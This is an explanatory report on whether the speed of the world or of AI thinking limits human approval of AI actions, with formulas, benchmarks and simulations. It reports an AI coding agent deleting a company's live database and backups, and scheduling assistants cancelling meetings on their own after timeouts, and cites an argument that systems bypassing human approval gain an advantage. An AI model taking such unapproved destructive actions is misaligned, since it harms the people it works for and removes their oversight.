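# Whether the speed of the world or the speed of AI limits human approval

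## What does it mean to say that the world, not the AI, limits human approval?

Human approval is a safeguard that requires a machine capable of acting on its own to get a person's agreement before each action. To say that the world limits human approval is to say that the time available for the person to answer depends on experiments, markets, machinery and opponents, which do not speed up when the AI thinks faster. Many people doubt that the safeguard can work with advanced AI, usually because they believe an AI that thinks thousands or millions of times faster than its supervisor could not wait for the supervisor to read and answer a request.

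An AI might need only one second to plan a month-long experiment that tests a new drug in mice. If the scientist in charge gets the plan in the afternoon and approves it the next morning, the results arrive on day 31 instead of day 30. An automated trading program, by contrast, might detect a gap between the prices of one share on two exchanges, which other programs will close within microseconds. Nobody can approve that trade, because the gap closes before the image of the request could travel from a person's eye to the brain. Both programs think far faster than any human, but only the trading program has no time to ask for approval, because the market moves too fast.

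Thinking time is how long the AI takes to decide what to propose, and world time is how long the result takes to arrive after someone acts. In the mouse experiment, thinking time is one second and world time is thirty days. The scientist uses case-by-case approval, which means a person must approve each action before anyone takes it. The trading firm cannot do that, so it uses advance authorisation. A person approves a class of actions beforehand and limits which shares the program may trade, how much money it may use and how much it may lose. The program then trades within those limits without further approval.

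People also routinely authorise actions in advance. *Superintelligence 5*, a set of reading-group notes on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, gives the example of someone stealing chewing gum from Target, the American retail chain. An employee can step in at once, even though Target as a company makes decisions much more slowly, because the company decided how to handle theft months or years earlier, when it wrote its procedures. A fast machine can likewise follow rules that people settled last month, so the dispute over speed is about case-by-case approval.

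### The argument, premise by premise

1. A person who approves an action needs time to read the request and answer it: seconds for a simple request, days for a hard one.
2. Case-by-case approval is possible whenever the answer arrives while the action can still achieve its purpose.
3. How long the action stays useful depends on the thing it acts upon: the growth of a tumour, the price on an exchange, the next move of an opponent.
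4. Faster thinking in the AI does not by itself make the tumour grow faster or the price move sooner.
5. Thinking speed by itself therefore does not rule out case-by-case approval. Where approval is impossible, events are moving too fast for people, and they would be too fast for people if the AI were slow as well.

If the premises hold, a faster AI can even make approval easier. Suppose a program has to propose a plan for an operation that a surgeon must start by six in the evening. If the program delivers the plan at noon rather than at five, the surgeon has six hours to consider it rather than one.

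The argument depends mostly on the third and fourth premises, and the fourth needs the words "by itself" because faster thinking can sometimes shorten the wait. If the opponent is another AI, faster thinking on that side does bring the next move sooner. If thought can replace an experiment, the month with the mice may shrink or disappear. The conclusion is also narrow. Having time to answer a request doesn't mean a person can judge it well, and a delay can do harm even if the action is still possible afterward.

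### The view it opposes

Bostrom gave the idea of a very fast mind its standard form in 2014. A speed superintelligence, in that book, is a system that can do what a human mind does, only much faster. The simplest case is a whole brain emulation, a working computer copy of a brain, on fast hardware. The blogger Milan, in *On the potential of superfast minds*, reproduces the passage in which Bostrom sets the speed at 10,000 times human. Such an emulation could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon; at a million times human speed, it could do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day. Bostrom then asks the reader to imagine having such a mind and watching a friend drop a teacup. The cup sinks towards the carpet over several hours while alarm creeps through the friend's nerves, and there is time to order a replacement, read a couple of scientific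 papers and take a nap. (A fall of one metre would in fact last about 75 minutes at that rate, which is still long enough for the nap.)

Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, used the same idea to introduce people to the dangers of AI. Critch points out that transistors can switch about 10 million times faster than brain cells fire, so digital minds might one day run 10 million times faster than human ones. To such minds, people would look like plants or rocks. The listener then watches a slow-motion video of people on a station platform, who barely seem to move. Critch estimated that the video was slowed about 100 times, though a reader who compared the frame rates got 26. Critch then asks the listener to imagine machines doing 10 million years of thinking and acting in one calendar year, surrounded by nearly motionless humans. Critch had tried this on about thirty people, half of them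 with the video, and found that it got them thinking about how things could go wrong.

Neither Bostrom in the teacup passage nor Critch was writing about approval procedures, but their pictures of a fast AI are easy to extend to them. Suppose a supervisor takes ten minutes to answer a request. An AI running at 10,000 times human speed experiences those ten minutes as about ten weeks, and one running at 10 million times human speed experiences them as 190 years. No organisation would employ a worker who had to stop for 190 years after every proposal, so people would either drop case-by-case approval or give up most of what the machine could do.

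The weak point is the step from the length of the wait to the harm it does. Ten subjective weeks is a long time to be idle, but the mice do not age ten weeks while the scientist reads. In Bostrom's own scene, the fast mind orders a new cup before the old one lands, but a courier still delivers it at ordinary speed. If delivery takes two days, the mind waits 55 subjective years, even though the order needed no human approval.

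Several of Critch's readers objected along these lines. One gave the example of a military drone that needs an operator's confirmation before it fires. Even if an AI had full control, the drone would still have to fly into position, turn, aim, refuel, rearm and be repaired. Kinetic energy rises with the square of speed, so moving the drone a hundred times faster would take about ten thousand times the energy. Another reader added that any plan that relies on people to act can move only as fast as they do. The writer Kevin Kelly and Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, have made related points about the pace of science at greater length.

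These objections refute the claim that actions speed up along with thoughts, but they support human approval less than they seem to. In the drone example, the operator's confirmation is the slowest step at the moment of firing, and removing the operator would speed up the shot, if only by seconds. One of Critch's defenders inferred that if relying on humans slows a system down, systems that bypass humans will have an advantage over those that don't. Engineering and physics limit how fast a drone can turn, but requiring a person to confirm each shot is a choice that a competitor can reject.

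Another defence of Critch was that a fast mind could keep working while it waits for people. It could hold thousands of conversations at once and weigh every sentence from several angles, while each human partner noticed only a prompt reply. A sceptic answered that the partners would still think and act at human speed. But while a supervisor spends ten minutes on a request, the system may be preparing for every likely question.

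The opposing view is most persuasive where the world responds quickly. *Superintelligence 5* records Bostrom's suggestion that a fast mind might cope with its slow surroundings by being very small or living in a virtual world. An AI that proves theorems or runs short programs gets its results in seconds or less, so a ten-minute wait for approval would take up most of its time. The two sides can agree about the mice and the share trade, but they disagree about how much of the work that matters resembles each.

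### Why chip speeds mislead

The figure of 10 million comes from comparing the speeds of components. *Superintelligence 5*, in its summary of Bostrom's chapter, also gives it as the speed of digital components relative to neurons. But the speed of components doesn't measure the speed of thought, as the researcher Ege Erdil showed in *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* (2024). A graphics processor, the kind of chip that runs most AI models, has an internal clock that ticks about a billion times a second. Synapses, the junctions between brain cells, typically fire between 1 and 100 times a second. Dividing the first rate by the second gives at least 10 million.

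Erdil objects that nothing useful happens in one tick. Fetching a number from the chip's nearest memory takes about 30 ticks. The basic operation of a language model is matrix multiplication, which combines two grids of numbers. On Nvidia's A100 chip, even the smallest multiplication takes about 4.5 microseconds, or more than six thousand ticks, and one large enough to use the chip efficiently takes about 100 microseconds. A typical large model has around 100 layers, each with at least two such multiplications that must happen one after the other. Two hundred of them take about 20 milliseconds and produce a single token, which is a word or part of a word.

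Each token takes about 20 milliseconds, which is about 28 million ticks at the A100's clock rate. Because a token requires so many steps, the component's ten-million-fold speed advantage is lost, and the output is about 50 tokens a second. Erdil converts that to roughly 20 words a second, compared with perhaps one word a second for a person typing quickly. But at multiplying whole numbers, Erdil estimates that computers are faster than people by a factor of ten billion or more. A single multiplier for "how much faster AI thinks" therefore means little unless the task is specified.

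### Three meanings of thinking faster

Output per second is the easiest measure to find. At the end of October 2026, the *LLM Leaderboard* from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis listed GPT-6 Astra at 58 to 79 tokens a second, depending on its settings, Claude Fable 5.1 at 55 to 65, Gemini 4 Carbon at 83 and Claude Opus 5.5 at 79 to 97. By Erdil's conversion, these speeds are about 22 to 39 words a second, some twenty to forty times faster than a quick typist. Even the slowest, about 1,300 words a minute, is several times faster than ordinary reading. The company's current method, described in its *Comparison of Models*, also counts the wait before the first token, which lowers GPT-6 Astra's speed to between 45 and 49 tokens a second.

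A supervisor does not have to read at that rate, because most of a model's output is working and only the proposal needs a yes or no. For approval the more telling measure is the time to one answer, which is thinking time as defined above. Today's leading models write out long chains of reasoning before they reply, and users can set how much. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* gives the effect of that setting on one model, with scores from the company's index of nine tests in office work, coding and science:

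| Effort setting | Index score | Minutes per task | Seconds until the answer begins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 43 | 3.1 | 3 |
| Medium | 52 | 6.6 | 6 |
| High | 55 | 8.0 | 37 |
| Extra high | 55 | 9.4 | 97 |
| Maximum | 57 | 19.2 | 200 |

The same model is six times slower when users want its best work. Claude Fable 5.2, which led the index in late November, took 41.5 minutes per task at its highest setting, according to Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard*. Operating a computer through its screen is also slow. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra takes about 40 minutes per task on OSWorld 2.0, which tests that skill, down from about 75 for GPT-5.6 Sol. If a supervisor takes ten minutes to approve the result of a 40-minute task, the total time rises by a quarter. GPT-6 Luna on its low setting averages 0.6 minutes per task, so a ten-minute approval would take nearly seventeen times as long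 as the work.

The slow-world argument should not depend on these figures, which may not last. Customers can already pay for more speed: Anthropic advertises a fast mode for *Claude Fable 5.2* that runs up to 2.5 times faster at twice the price. A much weaker model, Celeris-1, produces 1,663 tokens a second. In a reply to Erdil, an engineer who works on AI chips argued that much higher speeds are physically possible. If every connection in a network the size of GPT-3.5 had its own multiplying circuit, the model could run about a million times faster than a brain, though it would need about 310,000 times the silicon of one Nvidia H100 chip. Erdil doubted this because signals limited by the speed of light would take too long to cross so much silicon. The engineer answered that many small chips could share the work, and they did not settle the point. Although the engineer defended the million-fold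 speed-up as possible, he or she thought it would be of little use, because no robot could move that fast, no camera could gather enough light for a new picture, and research would run into the limits of the physical world at much lower speeds.

The number of copies running at once is different from the speed of each copy. A chip that needs 20 milliseconds to produce one token can work on many other requests during that time, so total output can grow enormously while each answer takes as long as before. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of finding a fact on the internet. A person running at ten times normal speed would find it ten times sooner, but ten people searching side by side would find it only a little sooner than one. Extra copies therefore do little to shorten the deadline for answering a particular request, unless the task splits into parts. They do increase the number of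 requests. A thousand copies that each ask one question an hour send their supervisors a new question every 3.6 seconds on average, even if every question could wait until tomorrow.

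## How much time does a decision leave for approval?

A decision leaves time for approval if the AI's thinking, the person's answer and the action all fit before the chance to act ends. To apply this to a real case, we have to define when that chance begins and ends. *Action Windows Are Inherently Temporal* (Zhan, Hong and colleagues, 2026) provides a usable definition in AWAIT, a robotics benchmark of simulated tasks in which a two-armed robot must act at the right moment, for example by catching a falling cup or turning off the heat before milk boils over.

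Each task has an action window, which opens when the conditions for success first hold and closes when they would first cease to hold if the robot did nothing more. In the milk task, the milk starts at 40 °C and warms by 2.4 degrees a second. The window opens at 60 °C and closes when the milk reaches 98 °C or overflows, whichever comes first. The simulated milk overflows at about 96 °C, so the window lasts 15.2 seconds.

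The words "if the robot did nothing more" exclude the robot's own behaviour from the measurement. Without them, the window would never close for a robot that prevents the overflow by switching the cooker off at 70 °C. Zhan and colleagues therefore calculate the closing time as though the milk went on heating undisturbed, so a robot has 15.2 seconds whether its computer is fast or slow.

People can often see a window coming. The milk needs about 8.3 seconds to warm from 40 to 60 °C, and anyone watching the pan during that time knows what will happen next. Those 8.3 seconds are the warning time. AWAIT sorts its tasks by how much notice the robot gets:

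- Six tasks have sudden windows, such as the falling cup, with no warning at all.
- Six have cued windows, which the robot can anticipate by watching a process such as the heating milk.
- In the remaining six, the robot opens the window itself. The first drop of glue inside the marked outline, for instance, starts a 30-second period in which the robot must press a handle into place.

A supervisor can take as long as they like to study and approve the whole plan for the glue task, because the 30 seconds don't start until the robot applies the glue.

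### The condition for approval

Start a clock at the moment when someone could first foresee the window. The window opens after the warning time N and closes after N + W, where W is its duration. Before then the AI must work out a proposal, which takes the thinking time A. The person must answer, which takes the approval time H, and the machine must carry out the action, which takes the execution time X. If these steps follow one another, approval is possible when

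A + H + X ≤ N + W

and the longest the person can take is N + W − A − X. If the answer arrives before the window opens, the machine simply holds the approved action until it does.

Suppose a tank will overflow 60 seconds after an alarm that nobody could have foreseen, and a valve takes 5 seconds to close. An AI that needs 40 seconds to find the right valve leaves the operator 60 − 40 − 5 = 15 seconds to approve the choice. An AI that needs 0.4 seconds leaves 54.6 seconds. Making the AI a hundred times faster more than triples the time for approval, because every second the AI saves goes to the operator. Further speed-ups could add at most 0.4 seconds, because the valve would still take 5 seconds to close. A gauge that showed the tank filling five minutes before the alarm would help far more, by adding 300 seconds.

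This calculation assumes that the tank behaves the same however fast the AI is. If a faster AI also makes events move faster, the window may shrink. The operator then has less time to approve the decision if the window shrinks by more than the 39.6 seconds saved in thinking time. The obvious example is an AI that faces AI opponents.

The condition also helps to explain why fast AI seems to leave no time for human approval. Suppose the tank overflows after 30 seconds instead of 60, and the operator needs 28 seconds to check a proposal. The slow AI, which thinks for 40 seconds, is too late even without approval. The fast AI could close the valve in 5.4 seconds on its own, but the operator's check raises the total to 33.4 seconds, which is too long. The operator now appears to have fallen behind because approval is the only obstacle, even though the fast AI leaves 24.6 seconds for it and the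 slow AI left none. Faster machines make new tasks possible, and in some of those tasks people will be the slowest part from the start.

The time left for each answer also depends on how often the AI must ask for approval. Three steps that each take 0.4 seconds of thinking and 5 seconds of execution use 16.2 of the original 60 seconds, which leaves 43.8 seconds for approval. A single request covering all three steps can use all of that time, but if the AI must ask before every step, there are only 14.6 seconds for each answer.

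### What approval costs when there is time for it

Much work has no closing time, only a cycle that people want to repeat as often as they can: propose a test, run it, read the result, propose the next. Without approval one cycle takes A + E, where E is the world time, counted here so as to include carrying out the action. Approval adds H. The relative cost of approval is therefore

H / (E + A)

Faster thinking shrinks A, which raises the relative delay from approval toward a limit of H / E as A goes to zero. For example, a day's approval adds at most a thirtieth to the time a thirty-day experiment takes.

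The same reasoning limits what faster thinking can achieve in the first place. Computer engineers call it Amdahl's law. Amdahl (1967), then at IBM, was arguing against the belief that large numbers of processors working side by side would soon outclass a single fast machine. About 40% of the instructions in the programs of the time did housekeeping on the data, and these apparently had to run one after another. Programmers might halve that share, though Amdahl thought it very unlikely that they could cut it to a third. Even then, extra processors could raise the total speed only about five to seven times. The paper contains no equation, but the law now usually takes this form:

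total speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

Here p is the share of the original time that the improvement affects, and s is how many times faster that share becomes. However large s gets, the total speed-up stays below 1 / (1 − p).

The table applies both formulas to two invented cases in which the AI's thinking becomes 1,000 times faster. In one, a laboratory spends ten days planning each thirty-day experiment, and a scientist takes a day to approve the plan. In the other, a programming agent thinks for a minute and runs a test for a minute, and an engineer takes ten minutes to approve the test.

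| | Laboratory | Software test |
|---|---|---|
| World time (E) | 30 days | 1 minute |
| Thinking time (A), before and after | 10 days; 14.4 minutes | 1 minute; 0.06 seconds |
| Approval time (H) | 1 day | 10 minutes |
| Cycle without approval, before and after | 40 days; 30.01 days | 2 minutes; 1.001 minutes |
| Cycle with approval, before and after | 41 days; 31.01 days | 12 minutes; 11.001 minutes |
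| Speed-up without approval | 1.33 times | 2.00 times |
| Speed-up with approval | 1.32 times | 1.09 times |
| Effect of approval on the faster cycle | 3.3% longer | about 11 times as long |

The thousandfold improvement speeds up the laboratory by a factor of about 1.33, because thinking took only a quarter of the original cycle. Approval then reduces its output from 12.2 experiments a year to 11.8. The software agent could run about 480 tests in an eight-hour day on its own, but only about 44 if the engineer approves each one. Approval already made the software cycle six times longer before the AI got faster, because each test takes only a minute.

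*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies Amdahl's formula to work that people share with AI agents and treats human thinking as the part that nothing can speed up. If a fifth of a project is so new that a person must think it through, the project can be finished at most five times faster, however many agents work on it. Here the human sets the limit, but this is compatible with the slow-world argument, and the table contains an example of each. After the speed-up, the experiment takes up 97% of the laboratory's approved cycle, while the wait for the engineer takes up 91% of the software cycle.

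Amdahl's law assumes a fixed job that someone wants done sooner. *The Novelty Bottleneck* also mentions the usual reply, Gustafson's law from 1988, which is that people with more processors tend to take on bigger jobs in the same time. Agents can likewise use their speed to do more routine tasks at once. If an agent works on nine other things while it waits ten minutes for an answer, the wait delays one result without wasting the agent's time.

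The agent may even be able to continue the same task while it waits. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, modelled agents that lack a piece of information and can search for it, ask a person or do work that doesn't depend on it. For example, an agent that needs to know which time zone defines a business day can write the rest of a sales report before it gets an answer. In their model, an agent with other work to do can be better off asking earlier, because it can do that work while the person responds. If the agent has six minutes of such work and the answer takes ten, the question adds four minutes rather than ten.

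This works less well for approval than for clarification. Wang and colleagues assume that every answer is correct and supplies everything the agent was missing, but an approver can say no, which wastes any work that relied on a yes. The saving is also small if each step depends entirely on the result of the last, as when each software test determines the next one. But if a laboratory knows by day 20 roughly what it will want to do on day 31, it can spend the day waiting for approval while the current experiment is still running, so the wait adds no delay.

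### Fast deadlines and fast consequences

People who say that something is "happening too fast for human approval" may mean either of two things. They may mean that the chance to act will soon be gone, or that the action will do its damage before anyone can stop it. The first is deadline speed and the second is consequence speed. They vary independently:

| | Effects soon become hard to undo | Effects are mild or easy to undo |
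|---|---|---|
| **The chance to act lasts seconds** | Destroying a drone that is approaching a port | Turning a space telescope towards a brief flash |
| **The chance to act lasts hours or longer** | Deleting a company's database | Starting a month-long experiment on mice |

In April 2026 an AI coding agent working for PocketOS, an American company that makes software for car rental firms, deleted the company's live database. Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds* reports the account of PocketOS's founder, Jeremy Crane. The agent, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in a test environment when it encountered mismatched credentials. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, which turned out to hold the live data and the latest backups. The deletion took nine seconds, and the process had no step for a person to confirm it. Crane at first believed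 that three months of reservations were lost, but the hosting company, Railway, later recovered the data.

The job was not urgent. The mismatched credentials would still have been there later that day, so the action window was practically unlimited, and a ten-minute wait for approval would only have delayed the job by ten minutes. But nobody could have stepped in during the nine seconds after the command ran, so a person could only have refused it beforehand.

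So prior approval is more valuable when an action's consequences follow quickly, and only a short deadline for acting rules it out. The PocketOS case is one of the clearest cases for making the AI wait, although it could easily be classed as an example of AI acting too fast for people.

Railway's remedy was to delay deletion. Abdelwahab explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that customers who deleted a volume on the company's website already had 48 hours to change their minds. The agent had used an older route, meant for other programs, that deleted volumes immediately. Railway has since added the same 48-hour delay to that route. Someone can now discover a mistaken deletion the next morning and reverse it, which moves it from the left column of the table to the right. That weakens the case for asking for approval first, provided somebody does look within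 the 48 hours.

When a decision has to be made quickly but its consequences are slow or mild, people can check it afterwards. NASA's Swift observatory looks for gamma-ray bursts, brief flashes of high-energy radiation from distant space. When it detects one, it sends the position to the ground within 20 seconds and turns towards the burst within 20 to 100 seconds. An astronomer could hardly read the alert and answer it in that time. If the telescope turns towards something uninteresting, it loses some observing time, and the staff can point it elsewhere.

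Neither remedy works well for the drone near the port, because the defender has seconds to act and nobody can restore a destroyed aircraft that turns out to have been harmless. People must either set the rules beforehand or accept that they will miss some chances to act while they decide.

### When delay costs a little at a time

The condition A + H + X ≤ N + W assumes that an opportunity keeps its full value until the window closes, but many lose value gradually. A repair is worth more today than tomorrow, and a shop with an outdated price loses some money every minute until somebody changes it. A late answer is then worse than an early one but better than none, so the approver needs a different rule. Review is worthwhile when the expected harm it prevents exceeds the loss from the delay.

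Say an AI proposes new prices for an online shop. One proposal in 50 contains an error that would cost £5,000, and a reviewer catches half of these errors. Reviewing a proposal therefore prevents £50 of harm on average. If the old prices lose the shop £3 a minute, a ten-minute review costs £30 and is worth it. A twenty-minute review costs £60 and isn't. The reviewer breaks even at just under 17 minutes. (The reviewer's wages would shorten that a little.)

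The AI's thinking speed is not part of this sum, but it can affect the result indirectly, through the work the AI would have done during the wait. The fast software agent lost ten tests while it waited ten minutes for an answer, and a faster agent with quicker tests would lose more. An AI with other useful work to do while it waits loses little. The AI's accuracy affects the sum directly. If errors fall from one proposal in 50 to one in 500, review prevents only £5 of harm and justifies a delay of less than two minutes.

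*A Call for Collaborative Intelligence* (2025), which argues for systems that combine people and AI agents, concedes that a human in the loop can become a bottleneck in time-critical work. It argues that a slight delay is acceptable for many complex tasks if human input makes success sufficiently more likely. It also expects the best amount of human involvement to fall as AI improves. AI's improvement is a better argument against case-by-case approval than its thinking speed, but that argument depends on knowing the error rate, and an organization that stops reviewing decisions because errors have become rare also stops collecting evidence that they are still rare.

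*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) extends the rule to a machine that takes many similar actions, some reviewed and some not. Let s be the share that nobody reviews, r the cost of reviewing one action, and d the expected harm of one unreviewed action when errors stay isolated. Let b measure how strongly errors spread from one unreviewed action to the next. The expected cost per action is then

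(1 − s) × r + s × d × (1 + b × s)

If errors don't spread, b is zero, and people should review every action if the harm exceeds the cost of review and none otherwise. If errors do spread, the last few actions released from review add the most harm, because they build on so many other unchecked ones. Whenever harm (d) is below the cost of review (r), the unreviewed share that minimizes the total of harm and review costs is (r − d) / (2 × b × d), up to a maximum of 1. In the worked example, the harm from an isolated mistake is a third of the cost of a review and the formula gives 0.78, so people should still check about a fifth of the actions.

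r should include the harm from delay, so it is higher for urgent actions. The formula treats all actions alike, but few supervisors would choose at random which fifth to review. A shop could let small price changes through without approval and hold any that cut a price by half.

An older experiment shows what happens when a system misjudges the harm caused by delay. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2011) describes software assistants that helped a research group at the University of Southern California for more than six months. Each assistant, called Friday, could reschedule its owner's meetings, order lunch and volunteer the owner for talks. Its hardest regular decision was whether the owner would get to a meeting on time. The owner was usually the better judge of this but didn't always answer.

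The first version of Friday learned from past choices when to ask, then waited as long as the answer took, while colleagues sat in the meeting room. The researchers next had Friday act alone if it got no answer within five minutes. One assistant then cancelled the group's weekly research meeting because the time had run out. Another volunteered its owner for a presentation the owner didn't want to give. A third delayed a single meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time, without accounting for the nuisance to everyone else.

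Scerri and colleagues replaced the fixed time limit with a calculation. The value of a decision at a given time is its expected quality minus the loss from waiting until then, which grows until a deadline and then stays constant. Because the owner's response time is uncertain, Friday averages over the possible times. Suppose the owner's decision is worth 100 points, Friday's own guess is worth 70, and each minute of waiting loses 2. An answer is worth waiting for if it comes within 15 minutes. If the owner answers after five minutes in 80% of cases and otherwise never, asking and then acting alone at the five-minute mark is worth 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 60 = 84 points, compared with 70 for acting at once. But if Friday's guess could cancel an important meeting, its value may be far below zero, which would make acting alone after five minutes a bad idea.

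The new version could also postpone a meeting to give a person more time to make the larger decision, a small step that people could easily reverse. If Friday delayed a meeting by 15 minutes, the harm from waiting fell back to its level 15 minutes earlier, though the delay inconvenienced the others somewhat. In simulated trials, the assistants tended to act alone more often when postponement caused either very little or very great inconvenience, and less often when the inconvenience was moderate.

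Where this kind of postponement is possible, the people involved partly control how much time there is for approval. Someone may be able to delay a tank's overflow by reducing the flow while the operator reads, though not by sending an email.

### Two simulations with the clock running

Two simulations from November 2026 provide numbers for the approval condition. In both, events continued while a decision was pending, but neither tested a human approver.

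AWAIT has 18 tasks, with average windows of 21.8 seconds for those the robot opens itself, 18.1 seconds for those with cues and 2.2 seconds for the sudden ones. The shortest, catching a dropped ruler, lasts a quarter of a second. While an AI agent computes, the simulated milk keeps heating and the cup keeps falling. Zhan and colleagues tested four kinds of agent, each with two different settings or models. They then repeated the tests with the agents' computing time counted as a tenth and a hundredth of its real length, and left the speed of the robot's arms unchanged. Five people also did all 18 tasks, in three of the six versions of each that the agents faced, by moving a pair of real arms, which the simulated ones copied. The scores are percentages:

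| | Self-opened windows | Cued windows | Sudden windows | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every AI agent, real time | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Best agent, computing 10 times faster | 50.0 | 44.4 | 13.8 | 36.1 |
| Best agent, computing 100 times faster | 55.6 | 50.0 | 46.8 | 50.8 |
| Human operators, real time | 91.1 | 97.8 | 67.2 | 85.4 |

In real time, the agents failed every task, even with no approval step to delay them. With OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, the simplest agent took about 12 seconds for each round of decisions, and the others took between 27 and 131 seconds. Most tasks need several rounds, so thinking and execution alone took longer than the window allowed. For this kind of work, the limit was the AI's speed. Zhan and colleagues left out the wait between sending a request to a remote model and receiving the first part of its reply, so an agent in a real kitchen would be even slower.

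A robot that scores zero may still have completed most of the task, since it gets no credit unless it finishes. The human scores measure people who steer the arms themselves. Reading and judging a machine's proposal is a different skill, and it could take longer than doing the job.

In one run, a faster AI left time for approval. The robot had to press a button, read a three-digit code and type it in within 30 seconds. With computing counted as ten times faster, an agent spent 4.1 seconds writing a short program that typed the whole code. The robot finished about 6 seconds after the code appeared, leaving 24 seconds that a supervisor could have used to check the program. At the agent's real speed, writing the program would have taken 41 seconds, so the code would have expired before there was anything to approve.

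In that run one decision covered 33 movement commands. Agents that decide more often have much less time to spare. In a further test, Zhan and colleagues gave every round of decisions a fixed delay, whatever the real computing time. When the delay was under 6% of the window, the agents scored between 35.7% and 62.7%. When it was 20% or more, they scored between 1.9% and 21.5%. Waiting just as long for a person's answer would have had the same effect in the simulation. For the milk task, 6% of the window is 0.9 seconds and 20% is 3 seconds. A supervisor who had to approve every round would need to answer in about a second to do little harm, but one who approved the whole plan before the robot turned on the heat would have no such time limit.

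Faster computing also helped less and less. Going from 10 to 100 times faster removed nine-tenths of the remaining computing time but raised the best agent's score only from 36.1% to 50.8%. Moving the arms still took time, and agents sometimes used the saved time badly. In one pair of runs, where an agent had to pick a block from a conveyor belt, the version with faster computing saved 3.2 seconds of computing before it closed the gripper, then lost 4.4 seconds to extra looking and repositioning.

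The other simulation includes an authorisation step. Borghoff, Bottoni and colleagues (2026), in *Guarded Swarms in the Loop*, simulated a stretch of coast that two flying drones and a ground vehicle defend against a small intruding aircraft. After the system has confirmed the intruder as a threat, it may send a drone to intercept only if a supervisor authorises the mission while the threat is still valid. The researchers varied how long the supervisor took and ran each setting 20 times:

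| Delay before authorisation | Runs in which the system released a mission |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | 20 of 20 |
| 5 seconds | 20 of 20 |
| 10 seconds | 20 of 20 |
| 20 seconds | 0 of 20 |

The threat stayed valid for about 18.5 seconds after the first confirmation, which explains why a 10-second delay did no harm and a 20-second delay was always fatal. The test included no delays between those two, but the cut-off should be close to 18.5 seconds. Before that point, a slower answer only delayed the start.

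The supervisor in these runs was a script that issued its authorisation after a preset delay. The test therefore shows how long a person would have, but not whether they could look at the evidence and reach a sound decision in 18 seconds.

The intruding aircraft accounted for only about 8.5 of those 18.5 seconds, the time it took to cross the view of a fixed camera. Each sighting renewed the threat, and the designers had decided that a confirmed threat should remain valid for 10 seconds after the last sighting. If they had chosen 20 seconds, the window would have lasted about 28.5 seconds, and the supervisor who took 20 seconds would presumably have been in time.

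The drawback of a longer setting is that the system would act on older evidence. The simulated intruder flew at 6 metres a second, so it could be 60 metres from its last known position after 10 seconds and 120 metres after 20. Borghoff and colleagues recommend that designers choose the setting based on how long a human decision is expected to take, as well as how often the sensors report.

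## Where must a fast thinker wait, and can it avoid waiting?

A fast thinker must wait whenever its next decision depends on a result that it cannot work out beforehand and that takes time to arrive. For example, cells have to divide, patients have to recover or relapse, and concrete has to harden. This report has so far treated the length of such waits as fixed, like the thirty days the laboratory spends on each experiment. People who expect AI to transform science within a few years doubt that it is fixed, because a good enough thinker might find a quicker test or do without one.

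In *Thinkism*, a 2008 essay on his blog The Technium, Kevin Kelly argued that even a superhuman AI would have to wait for experiments. Kelly was answering a scenario in which an AI smarter than any human solves protein folding within hours, emails orders to a dozen laboratories, and two days later receives proteins that assemble themselves into a tiny machine, which builds better machines. Kelly replied that if such an AI appeared on 12 February 2045, not much would happen the next day. He calls the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems "thinkism." Nobody can discover how cells age by reading everything biologists have published, because much of the necessary data doesn't exist. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would still need a collider to learn anything new about particles. Even if a simulated cell runs faster than a real one, researchers must check it against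 real cells, which live at their own pace.

One part of the scenario has since come close to happening. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold program predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory methods that could take months per protein. But DeepMind had trained it on well over 100,000 shapes that experimenters had measured during the previous half-century. Computation could replace so many later experiments because it could draw on these results, and research on ageing has no comparable archive.

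Dario Amodei expects far more from AI than Kelly does but accepts much of Kelly's argument. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) lists five things that hold back even a very intelligent system, including the laws of physics, which set some limits outright, and the constraints people impose through laws and habits. Data may also be missing, as in particle physics, which has plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them. Some systems are chaotic, so small measurement errors grow exponentially. If the errors double every day, measurements a million times more precise extend a forecast by only about 20 days. Beyond that, the only way to find out what happens is to wait and observe.

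The fifth factor is the speed of the outside world. Amodei notes that many experiments build on the result of the one before. If a project needs k experiments in sequence and each takes a time E, it lasts at least k × E, however many laboratories take part. Amodei guesses that AI could fit the next 50 to 100 years of biology into 5 to 10 years, but doubts that it could fit 100 years into one. He thinks a drug that works really well could get from start to finish in about a year. At that pace, researchers could make ten attempts in ten years, each using the results of earlier ones, but a one-year project would have to succeed on its first attempt.

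Amodei also has evidence that good ideas, and not only experiments, have been scarce. Biologists had known since the 1980s about CRISPR, which bacteria use to defend themselves against viruses, but they took another 25 years to realise that they could edit genes with it. Part of that delay came from missing evidence, because experiments on yoghurt bacteria did not confirm what CRISPR does until 2007. But bacteria grow overnight, so those experiments could have taken weeks if someone had thought of them in 1990.

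### How long the waits are

The durations for animal studies below come from the OECD's guidelines for testing chemicals, and the range for trials comes from the US Food and Drug Administration.

| Process | Duration |
|---|---|
| Human cells in a dish divide once | About a day |
| Rats receive daily doses in a standard toxicity study | 90 days |
| Rats live through a standard cancer study | 24 months |
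| Patients take part in a phase 3 trial, the last large test before a drug's approval | 1 to 4 years |
| TSMC builds its first chip factory in Arizona and starts volume production | About 3½ years (2021 to 2024) |
| Builders complete Vogtle 3, a nuclear reactor in Georgia, from first concrete to commercial operation | About 10 years (2013 to 2023) |

Some of these waits are much harder to shorten than others. A cancer study in rats takes two years however well it is planned, because that is most of a rat's life and tumours can take that long to appear. The ten years at Vogtle included a contractor's bankruptcy and much repeated work. Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 6, a larger reactor in Japan, took four years from the start of construction in 1992 to commercial operation in 1996. Better planning might therefore have cut Vogtle's construction time by more than half.

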